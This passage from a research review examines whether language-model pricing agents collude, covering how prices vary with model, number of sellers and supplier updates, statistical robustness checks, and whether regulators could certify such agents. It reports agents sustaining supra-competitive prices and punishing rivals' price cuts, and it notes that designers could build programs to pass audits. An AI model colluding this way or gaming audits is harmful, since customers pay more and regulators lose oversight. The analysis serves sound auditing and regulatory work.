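| Gemini, summary agent names probabilities and does not see it | 0.26 | Summary agent, 71% |
| Gemini, summary agent names one price and sees rival's price | 0.28 | Summary agent, 86% |
| Gemini, summary agent names one price and does not see it | 0.25 | Full-record agent, 75% |
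| GPT-5.6 Terra with medium reasoning, one price, both see | 0.34 | Full-record agent, 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra without reasoning, one price, both see | 0.36 | Equal |

Prices stayed far above the competitive range in all six cases, but the division of profit changed with the model, its reasoning setting and what one agent could see. In several Gemini runs, one agent held a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it, a pattern that Bichler and colleagues call "anchor-and-harvest". Each row describes a single run, so repeating the same set-up might produce a different winner. The high prices are more credible than the division of profit because they recur across the rows.

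Lee reports that in the quantity market of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, too, mixing models from different suppliers had little effect on collusion. Mixed pairs drawn from GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. So whether diverse software protects customers depends on which programs are competing.

### More sellers

Economists usually expect collusion to become harder as the number of firms grows, because each firm gets a smaller share of the collusive profit and can win more customers by undercutting. Keppo and colleagues tested this with patient DeepSeek-R1 agents and found price rises of 22% with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five.

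Much of the odd-looking rise at three sellers may come from the benchmark. In the standard demand formula, adding a firm lowers the Nash price and raises the monopoly price, so the same degree of collusion produces a larger percentage rise over the Nash price. The table assumes that Keppo and colleagues measured each rise from the Nash price for that number of sellers. Its fourth column gives the lowest discount factor at which the threat of permanent Nash pricing sustains the monopoly price.

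| Sellers | Nash price | Monopoly price | Discount factor needed | Price rise | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 0.39 | 22% | about 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 0.49 | 36% | about 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.56 | 11% | about 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.62 | 3% | below 0.1 |

On this scale, collusion is about equally strong with two and three sellers and then drops sharply. Incentives alone do not explain the drop, because the patient agents' discount factor of 0.95 was well above the threshold for sustaining the monopoly price, even with five sellers. The agents still did not reach that price, perhaps because several firms have to stop undercutting at the same time. Keppo and colleagues also report that agreement came later with each additional seller, so longer runs might have changed the result for five.

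Other models do not show the same limit. Lee's four-firm markets reached profit indices of 0.79 with Claude and 0.72 with Gemini. Bichler and colleagues ran one market with three Gemini agents and one with four, and let the agents read the full price record. The three agents kept starting and ending price wars, while the four agents charged the maximum price from period 74 onwards. A competition authority therefore cannot rely on a fourth or fifth competitor to break up high prices if all the firms use language models.

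Firm size also matters. Deshpande and Jacobson set up a quantity market with five GPT-4 firms whose initial market shares ranged from 35% to 5%. The four larger firms produced less than their Nash quantities, which raised average prices by 12–32%. The smallest firm produced more than its Nash quantity and earned over twice its Nash profit in some periods. It could profit from the others' restraint because its own output hardly affected the price.

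When the researchers replaced GPT-4 in the largest firm with the program that always chooses the most profitable reply, prices moved towards the Nash level. Replacing it in the two largest firms brought prices almost to that level. The researchers propose such replacements as a form of regulation, but this would be hard to apply because the program needs the exact demand and cost formulas, which real firms and regulators don't know. Still, the experiment suggests that a change of software at a large firm can affect prices much more than the same change at a small one.

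### When one supplier updates every firm

Firms that buy from the same supplier may receive a new model on the same day, in which case the market goes directly from two old agents to two new ones without forming a mixed pair. The GPT-5.2 replication is the relevant evidence for that case, while the mixed-pair results apply if one firm updates first.

Lee's results show how different the two routes can be. If two of the four firms in an all-Claude market switch to DeepSeek, the profit index falls from 0.79 to 0.33, and if all four switch, it falls to 0.24. If an all-DeepSeek market moves to Gemini, the first two firms to switch raise the index from 0.24 to 0.73, and the other two add nothing. Switching half the firms can thus produce almost the whole change. An update that reaches all firms at once would skip the mixed stage, and with it any period in which some firms profit at the others'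 expense.

These comparisons are between markets that started with no price history, whereas a real update happens in a market that is already running. The new model receives its predecessor's price record and perhaps its notes, which could make prices more persistent than the comparisons suggest. Gemini's influence in Lee's markets depends on its opening price of 3.00, which it set with no price history. After the first 30 periods, Gemini firms changed their prices in only 8% of periods and Claude firms in 3%, so if Gemini took over a firm in a market that had been at 1.50 for months, it might keep that price. Researchers could test this by replacing the model halfway through a run and leaving the price record in place.

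The order of the updates may then also matter. If one firm updates a week before the other and the mixed pair starts a price war, both new agents will later read about that war in their records. Two firms that update together would have no such war in their records, even though they end up with the same software.

A shared supplier also connects otherwise unrelated markets. If a thousand pairs of shops use the same model, one new version could raise or lower prices in all of them overnight, without any shop deciding to change them. Such a jump would be easier to trace than a gradual change if someone has recorded when the version changed. Bichler and colleagues recommend that firms log the model version along with the prompt, the agent's memory and the information it receives.

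Without such records, even researchers cannot always tell whether a model has changed. Lee collected half the runs on 16 September 2026 and the other half the next day, and could not rule out that a supplier had altered its model in between. In the market with Gemini and GPT, the mean profit index was 0.05 on the first day and 0.65 on the second (p = 0.011). This is weak evidence of an update, because across eleven combinations of models, chance alone would produce at least one difference this significant about one time in nine.

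## Checks to pass before calling a finding stable

High prices in a simulation may support the claim that prices are reliably high, or the claim that the agents use a collusive strategy. Customers pay more whatever the cause, but predicting how long the high prices will last also requires knowing the agents' strategy.

Agents can charge collusive prices without responding to a rival's price cuts, and the reverse is also possible. Tran and Yu trained one version of a small language model against a scripted rival that copied its last price, and another against a rival that often undercut it. They then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. Both pairs charged about 2.00, slightly above the monopoly price. When the researchers forced one firm to cut its price by 10%, the model trained against the copier did not respond, so the cut was profitable. The model trained against the undercutter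 matched the cut in full, and the cut lost money. In eight runs that Tran and Yu carried out with GPT-5.2, the rival also matched forced cuts, but only two of the runs settled at cartel-like prices.

### Eight checks in order of cost

The table lists eight checks, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive for a language-model agent.

| Check | What a pass supports | What a failure rules out |
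|---|---|---|
| Repeat with new seeds | The average price recurs in this set-up | The price is typical of the set-up |
| Rescale the currency | The price follows costs and demand | The market alone explains the price level |
| Paraphrase the prompt | The result holds for prompts of this kind | The result belongs to the model whatever its prompt |
| Change the model version | The tendency outlasts one release | The result applies to a supplier's models in general |
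| Re-match frozen agents | High prices do not need the training partner | Each agent has a strategy that works with unfamiliar partners |
| Allow further learning | Prices stay high, or recover, within the period tested | High prices last while firms keep learning |
| Force deviations | The rival's response makes the tested cuts unprofitable | Punishment deters those cuts |
| Find the best response | Neither firm has a better plan against the other's fixed strategy | The two strategies form an equilibrium |

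To test whether prices are reliably high, researchers can change the seeds, units, wording and model version, and let the agents keep learning. Forced deviations, re-matching and the best-response check test whether the agents are using a collusive strategy. Agents that ignore their rivals also pass the re-matching test, so a pass is weak evidence of collusion without a forced deviation.

The checks that take less compute each require another batch of runs. A batch of 40 runs of 200 periods with an 8-billion-parameter model took Tran and Yu about one hour on a graphics processor, including the forced deviations. They estimate that the deviation test takes about as much compute as the run itself, because it continues the market twice, once with the price cut and once without it.

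The checks go in a different order for a Q-learning agent, because finding the best response is one of those that need the least computation. With the standard 15-price grid, reducing the initial error to a millionth of its size takes roughly 0.9 million updates, while training a single pair takes two million periods or more.

Nobody can do the exact calculation for a language-model agent that reads 100 periods of prices and its own notes, because there are far too many possible texts. A researcher can instead try a list of plans, such as price cuts of different sizes that last for one, five or twenty periods, or train a new agent against the fixed one. If any of these raises profit, the strategies are not an equilibrium, but if none does, the search may have missed a better plan.

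The result of a forced-deviation test can depend on the size of the price cut and on recent prices. In pairs where the rival matched price cuts, Tran and Yu found that cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, while cuts of 20% lost money. After they fixed both prices at 2.00 for eight periods, a 10% cut was profitable in nearly all of these pairs. The test should therefore use several sizes of cut and start from several price histories.

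### Changing the currency

Tran and Yu also tested several openly available models with all costs and prices multiplied by ten. This scaling does not change the price index of any equilibrium, but most of the agents' indices changed.

| Model | Price index, original currency | Price index, amounts ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Phi-4 | 0.85 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.96 | 0.25 |
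| Qwen3-4B | 2.02 | 1.87 |

An experimenter who tested Phi-4 in only one of these currencies could have concluded that it colludes or that it competes, depending on the currency. In the most extreme case, Tran and Yu trained a small model against itself, and it learned to charge its cost plus 0.50. When the amounts grew tenfold, it still added only 0.50.

The index can move even if the agents respond to the market, because patient firms can sustain many different prices and the digits may influence which one they settle on. Two firms might find it easier, for instance, to settle on 2.00 than on 1.93, and on 19.00 than on 20.00. Whether or not the agents ignore the market, a moving index means that the price level depends on something other than supply and demand.

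Fish and colleagues ran a third of their experiments in each of three currencies and pooled the results, so the average does not depend on a single currency. Testing whether the agents respond to the digits in the prices requires comparing results between currencies. With seven runs per currency and prompt, that comparison would detect only large differences.

Another easy check is a placebo, which is to tell the agents in the prompt that only the current period counts, so they have no reason to fear later punishment. Mistral-7B's price index was 0.69 with this instruction and 0.75 without it, so fear of punishment cannot explain much of its high price. GPT-5.2's index fell from 1.23 to 0.01 with the instruction.

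### Counting runs instead of periods

Statistical tests usually assume independent observations. Prices in successive periods of one run are not independent, because each agent reacts to earlier prices. The two firms' prices within a run also depend on each other.

Suppose 21 runs each settle on a constant price, and a researcher records the last 50 periods. The data contain 1,050 average prices but only 21 different pieces of information. The 95% interval for the mean is

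mean ± t × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation between runs, n is the number of runs and t is a multiplier that approaches 1.96 as n grows. With the standard deviation of 0.184 that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found between Q-learning pairs, 21 runs give an interval of ±0.084. A researcher who treated all 1,050 periods as independent would report ±0.011, which would really take about 1,024 runs.

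The number of runs needed depends heavily on the agents. Tran and Yu report an interval of ±0.72 for GPT-5.2's price index from eight runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.86.

| Number of runs | 95% interval if the standard deviation is 0.184 | 95% interval if it is 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±0.23 | ±1.07 |
| 10 | ±0.13 | ±0.62 |
| 21 | ±0.084 | ±0.39 |
| 100 | ±0.037 | ±0.17 |
| 1,024 | ±0.011 | ±0.05 |

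A small pilot can show how much prices vary between runs before a researcher decides how many runs to pay for. In the study by Keppo and colleagues, ten runs were enough for the patient DeepSeek-R1 pairs because their average prices had a standard deviation of only 0.027, or 0.06 on the price index. GPT-5.2's prices vary so much more that ten runs would hardly distinguish competition from monopoly.

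Fish and colleagues follow this principle in their main comparison of prompts, where they average each run's final prices and use one firm per run. Their tests of implanted plans are harder to interpret because the 3,024 new prices in the price-war test come from only 42 original runs, 72 from each. If the reported p-value was calculated as though all these prices were independent, it overstates the strength of the evidence. The result is still unlikely to be due to chance, because the undercutting sentences had the opposite effect.

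The same issue arises when researchers force several deviations in one run. Tran and Yu forced 24 price cuts of 10% in eight GPT-5.2 runs. On average, the rival lowered its price by 1.01 for every 1.00 cut, with an interval of ±0.11 across cuts. A rival that only maximised its current profit would have lowered its price by 0.37 for every 1.00 cut.

In the worst case, the three cuts in a run all produce the same response and count as only one observation. The lower end of the interval then drops to 0.77, still well above 0.37. In a second test, the deviating firm charged its most profitable price for a single period. The average response was 1.04 but varied more, and the lower end of its interval falls below the benchmark when each run counts once. The evidence that GPT-5.2 punishes price cuts therefore comes mainly from the 10% test.

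For agents whose weights change in training, the relevant comparison is across training runs. In one of Tran and Yu's trained models, the response to a 10% price cut was 1.00 ± 0.01. That interval comes from testing one model many times. When the researchers trained the model with nine different seeds, copies punished the cut enough to make it unprofitable in only four of the nine cases.

Re-matching agents from different training runs can also lead researchers to overcount independent results. Ten trained pairs contain 20 agents, which can form 180 new pairs, but all 180 results come from ten training runs. If one run produced two unusual agents, they would affect 36 of the new pairs.

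### Small counts and wide intervals

Some checks give a yes or no for each run, such as whether it ended at a cartel-like price. If k of n runs do, the observed share is p = k/n. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty in a small count:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. GPT-5.2's two cartel-like runs in eight give an interval of about 7% to 59%, so such outcomes could be rare or could occur more than half the time. The four seeds in nine that showed punishment give about 19% to 73%. Tran and Yu report a slightly wider range, 14% to 79%, because they use an exact method that is more conservative with small samples.

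Even if none of 20 runs ends at a high price, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 16%, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval.

### What counts as a pass

A small experiment can miss a large difference, so a result isn't shown to be stable just because changing the currency or the wording produced no statistically significant difference. A check that required only this would be easiest to pass with the fewest runs.

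A better approach is to choose in advance how much change would be acceptable. If the limit is 0.10 on the price index, the result passes when the entire 95% interval for the difference lies between −0.10 and 0.10. It fails when the entire interval lies outside that range, and otherwise the check is inconclusive. With a standard deviation of 0.184 and two groups of 21 runs, the interval extends about 0.115 on either side of the difference, so even groups with identical averages would not pass. They would need about 27 runs each.

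When Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profit, average prices were almost identical to those without the instruction. But if the price indices varied between runs as much as those of the Q-learning pairs, the interval for the difference would be about ±0.14. The result would then rule out a collapse to the Nash price but not a moderate change.

A finding can be useful without passing every check, but a failed check limits what the researcher can claim. If a result holds for one model and fails for its successor, the researcher can still claim it for the first model.

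### Treating prompts as a sample

Most experiments draw conclusions about a model from one prompt or a few. Those conclusions apply to other prompts only if the tested ones represent what firms would write. It therefore makes sense to treat prompts as a sample from a larger population, as researchers treat runs.

Suppose a researcher tests P prompts with the same number of runs each, for a total of N runs. The variance of the overall mean is

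σ²(prompts)/P + σ²(runs)/N

where σ(prompts) is the standard deviation between the prompts' true average price indices and σ(runs) is the standard deviation between runs with the same prompt. Adding runs shrinks only the second term. If there are just two prompts, even a million runs cannot reveal how a third would behave.

As an illustration, let the standard deviation be 0.20 between prompts and 0.18 between runs. The researcher can afford 42 runs in total.

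| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Standard error of the mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 0.144 | ±1.83 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.081 | ±0.20 |
| 14 | 3 | 0.060 | ±0.13 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.042 | ±0.08 |

The interval for two prompts is so wide because two averages are very little evidence of how much prompts vary. With 14 prompts, the same 42 runs give a useful estimate. Using a new prompt for every run gives the most precise overall mean, but the researcher cannot tell how much of the variation comes from the prompts. Two or three runs per prompt are a reasonable compromise.

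Subtracting the part due to chance from the variance of the prompts' averages gives an estimate of the variance between prompts. If 14 prompts are run three times each, their averages have a variance of 0.051, and runs of the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.18, then chance accounts for 0.18²/3, or about 0.011. The remaining 0.040 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.20 between prompts.

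The actual variation may be greater. Garra's DeepSeek agents had a price index of 0.57 with the profit prefix and about −0.16 with the undercutting prefix. But the prefixes give different advice, so this gap is weak evidence of how much the index varies between ordinary prompts.

### Evidence from paraphrases

Tran and Yu ran a stricter paraphrase test in a trading market, where an agent privately learns the value of an asset and decides how much to order. They drew on work by Sclar and colleagues and by Mizrahi and colleagues that evaluates language models with several prompts. They used four versions of the instructions, all containing the same information: the original, one with every sentence reworded, one in the language of finance and one in terse notes.

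They then compared a thin market, where the agent's orders move the price a lot, with a deep market, where other trading hides them. The table shows how many units Qwen3-8B ordered per unit of value when it was the only informed trader.

| Instructions | Thin market | Deep market |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Every sentence reworded | 0.95 | 1.41 |
| Language of finance | 0.94 | 1.32 |
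| Terse notes | 1.32 | 1.60 |
| Most profitable amount | 0.50 | 2.00 |

Changing only the prompt's wording doubled the agent's orders in the thin market. But with all four wordings, it ordered too much in the thin market and too little in the deep one. The conclusion that it adjusts too little to market depth therefore survives rewording, but how much it trades depends on the wording.

Tran and Yu draw conclusions only from contrasts that hold within a prompt. A pricing experiment can do the same by comparing patient and myopic agents under each wording. If one wording raises all prices by 0.20, the increase cancels out of the comparison. The remaining uncertainty comes from wordings that affect patient and myopic agents differently.

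Researchers should also choose their paraphrases before they see any prices, and check that none of them changes the goal or adds information, because even one added number can invalidate the test. When Tran and Yu added a reference price of 1.34 to the instructions of 19 trained models, 12 of them switched from the price they had learned to 1.34 and stayed there.

Details that have to appear in the prompt but shouldn't matter can be varied at random between runs, so that one arbitrary number cannot push every run in the same direction. For example, Fish and colleagues tell the agent that no customer would pay more than a certain price, which they draw at random from between 1.5 and 2.5 times the monopoly price.

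### Stopping a run when prices agree

Keppo and colleagues end a run once the firms' prices have stayed within 5% of each other for 100 consecutive periods, or at period 1,000 if that never happens. This saves a lot of computing time, since a full run takes 48 to 72 hours, but it can make prices look more stable than they are.

Suppose two agents alternate between 120 periods at 1.80 and 120 periods of price war, when their prices average 1.50 and differ by more than 5%. Their long-run average price is 1.65, a price index of 0.39. The rule would end every run during a stretch at 1.80, so the data would leave out the price wars that follow and show a price of about 1.80, an index of 0.72.

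The rule also does not require constant prices. Two firms that both start at 1.80 and cut their prices by 0.3 cents per period would meet the condition after 100 periods, with prices at 1.50 and still falling. The rule can also understate collusion, because a run that stops at a competitive price leaves no time for prices to rise later.

Keppo and colleagues report the average price for conditions that met the stopping rule, but the lowest price in period 1,000 for those that did not. If one firm charges 1.50 and the other 1.70, the average is 9% above the Nash price but the lowest price is only 2% above it. This difference in measures may therefore explain part of the apparent collapse of collusion with five sellers or with a Q-learning rival.

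A fixed length and a fixed scoring window avoid both problems. The 30 runs with different levels of patience took about 238 hours in total and lasted 165 periods on average. Continuing all of them to period 1,000 would have taken about six times as long. A faster option is to continue a few randomly chosen runs to period 1,000 and see whether their prices hold.

### Other choices that favour stability

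Researchers can also make a finding look stable by choosing which runs to examine. After their main experiment, Tran and Yu retested the two cartel-like GPT-5.2 runs and found that the rival matched every 10% price cut in full. They acknowledge that they selected these runs because of their prices. The retest supports the claim that GPT-5.2 punishes price cuts once it has reached cartel-like prices, but how often it reaches them has to be estimated from all eight runs.

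Researchers may select models before the pricing experiment begins. Fish and colleagues first tested five models as single sellers, and only GPT-4 found the monopoly price, which it did in all three runs. Excluding models that cannot do the job is sensible, since firms would be unlikely to use them. But the results then apply to models that are good at finding profitable prices, and a claim that "language models collude" would need a wider sample.

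How researchers handle failed answers also matters. In Tran and Yu's main experiment with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, about 9% of the replies contained no readable price. The program then kept the previous price, which made prices change less often. Tran and Yu estimate that this could shrink the measured responses to price cuts by about a tenth. Fish and colleagues instead ask the model again, up to ten times.

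A single average price or profit index can hide instability between runs. In Tran and Yu's experiment, GPT-5.2's price index averaged 1.23, which suggests prices above the monopoly level, while its profit index averaged 0.27, which suggests only a modest gain over competition. Neither average describes a typical run. The eight price indices ranged from 0.19 to 2.41, and none came within 0.15 of their average.

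Tran and Yu's runs lasted 100 periods, and prices in two of them were still falling at the end. Fish and colleagues ran the same model with the same prefix for 300 periods and found a price index of 0.70. That is within Tran and Yu's interval of 0.51 to 1.95, so the two results do not conflict, but prices also had more time to fall in the longer runs. A plot of every run would show such differences better than either index.

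### Changes in a hosted model

A model that runs on the supplier's computers can change between two experiments. Suppliers often offer both a dated version and a general name that refers to whichever version is current. Tran and Yu used dated versions, except in eleven early runs where they called two models by their general names. It may not be possible to replicate those runs exactly.

A model can answer the same request differently even if it hasn't been updated. Tran and Yu duplicated running markets, gave both copies the same seeds and forced no price cut in either. The copies gave the same answer in 94–98% of cases with a model on the researchers' own computers, but in only 23–45% through OpenAI's interface. To detect an update, a researcher therefore needs to compare many answers from before and after the suspected change.

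Alternating between the conditions of an experiment offers some protection against model updates during the experiment. If a researcher runs all the profit-prefix markets in January and all the undercutting ones in February, the effect of an update between them looks like an effect of wording. If the two kinds of run alternate, an update affects both. In spring 2025, Fish and colleagues tested the prompt that expresses a preference for earlier profit and compared the results with runs from more than a year before. That comparison assumes that the supplier had not changed the named version of GPT-4 in between.

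Replacing a model on purpose can introduce other changes. In their main GPT-4 experiment, Fish and colleagues put the prefix and the market data in one message. For GPT-5.2, they moved the prefix to the system prompt, a separate place for standing instructions. The lower profits with GPT-5.2 could come from the newer model, the prefix's new position or both. Testing each model with both formats would separate the effects.

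### Could a regulator certify pricing agents?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso propose their tests as a "pre-deployment standard" for pricing software. A firm or an authority would run them on a frozen copy of a program before its release. This would fill a gap, because market records show only how programs behave with their current rivals.

Researchers disagree about what such a test should measure. Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices are what harm customers, and that language models are so opaque that measuring outcomes is the only feasible way to diagnose the problem. Tran and Yu object that an enforced cartel calls for a different remedy than prices that are high because agents misread their market. Both points matter for certification, because the pair that charged 2.00 and ignored price cuts would pass a test based only on punishment, even though its customers paid more than the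 monopoly price. A test based only on prices would not show whether a new competitor was likely to bring them down.

Another approach, which Tran and Yu attribute to Hartline and colleagues, is to audit firms by regret, the difference between what a firm earned and what it could have earned with better prices against the prices its rivals actually charged. Two firms that both charge the monopoly price have large regret, because either could have earned more by undercutting the other. This method can use market records, but it requires a good estimate of demand. It also flags a firm that commits to a price of 1.65 while its rival charges 1.55, because the firm could have earned about 8% more with the rival's price held fixed, even though it makes no threats.

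A certificate would have to name everything that could change the result, including the model version, the full prompt, the data the agent sees and the format of its memory. Tran and Yu found that GPT-5.2 no longer fully matched price cuts when they changed the sentence stating its objective. An authority could not just ban suspicious words, because apparently harmless phrases can raise prices, as Fish and colleagues point out.

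The choice of rivals is just as important, because a program that prices competitively against most others may sustain high prices when it meets a copy of itself, which will happen if several firms buy the same product. An authority would therefore need to test the program against copies of itself, common competing products and scripted programs, and update this set of rivals as the market changed. If an agent continues to learn after release, a test of the frozen program would no longer be valid once learning resumed.

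Strong guarantees also require many runs. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in twenty ends at a collusive price, an authority would need 59 runs with no collusive outcome, because 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times is just under 0.05. Eight such runs would only show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below about 31%. If all 59 runs used the same prompt, the guarantee would cover only that prompt.

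Firms might design their programs to pass an audit. Tran and Yu warn that designers can learn from an audit what auditors look for, and that a test with one-period price cuts can miss an agent that punishes only large or persistent cuts. An authority could keep the exact tests secret and vary the size and length of the cuts. It would also need a copy of the program or a realistic replica of its market, since forcing price cuts in a live market would affect real customers.

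For now, the checks are better suited to a dated test report than to a general certificate. The report could list the model version, prompt, rivals and number of runs, and the firm would repeat the tests whenever one of these changed. This would also address a concern raised by a senior US Department of Justice official, quoted by Fish and colleagues, that a company cannot claim a serious antitrust compliance programme if nobody understands how its pricing technology works.
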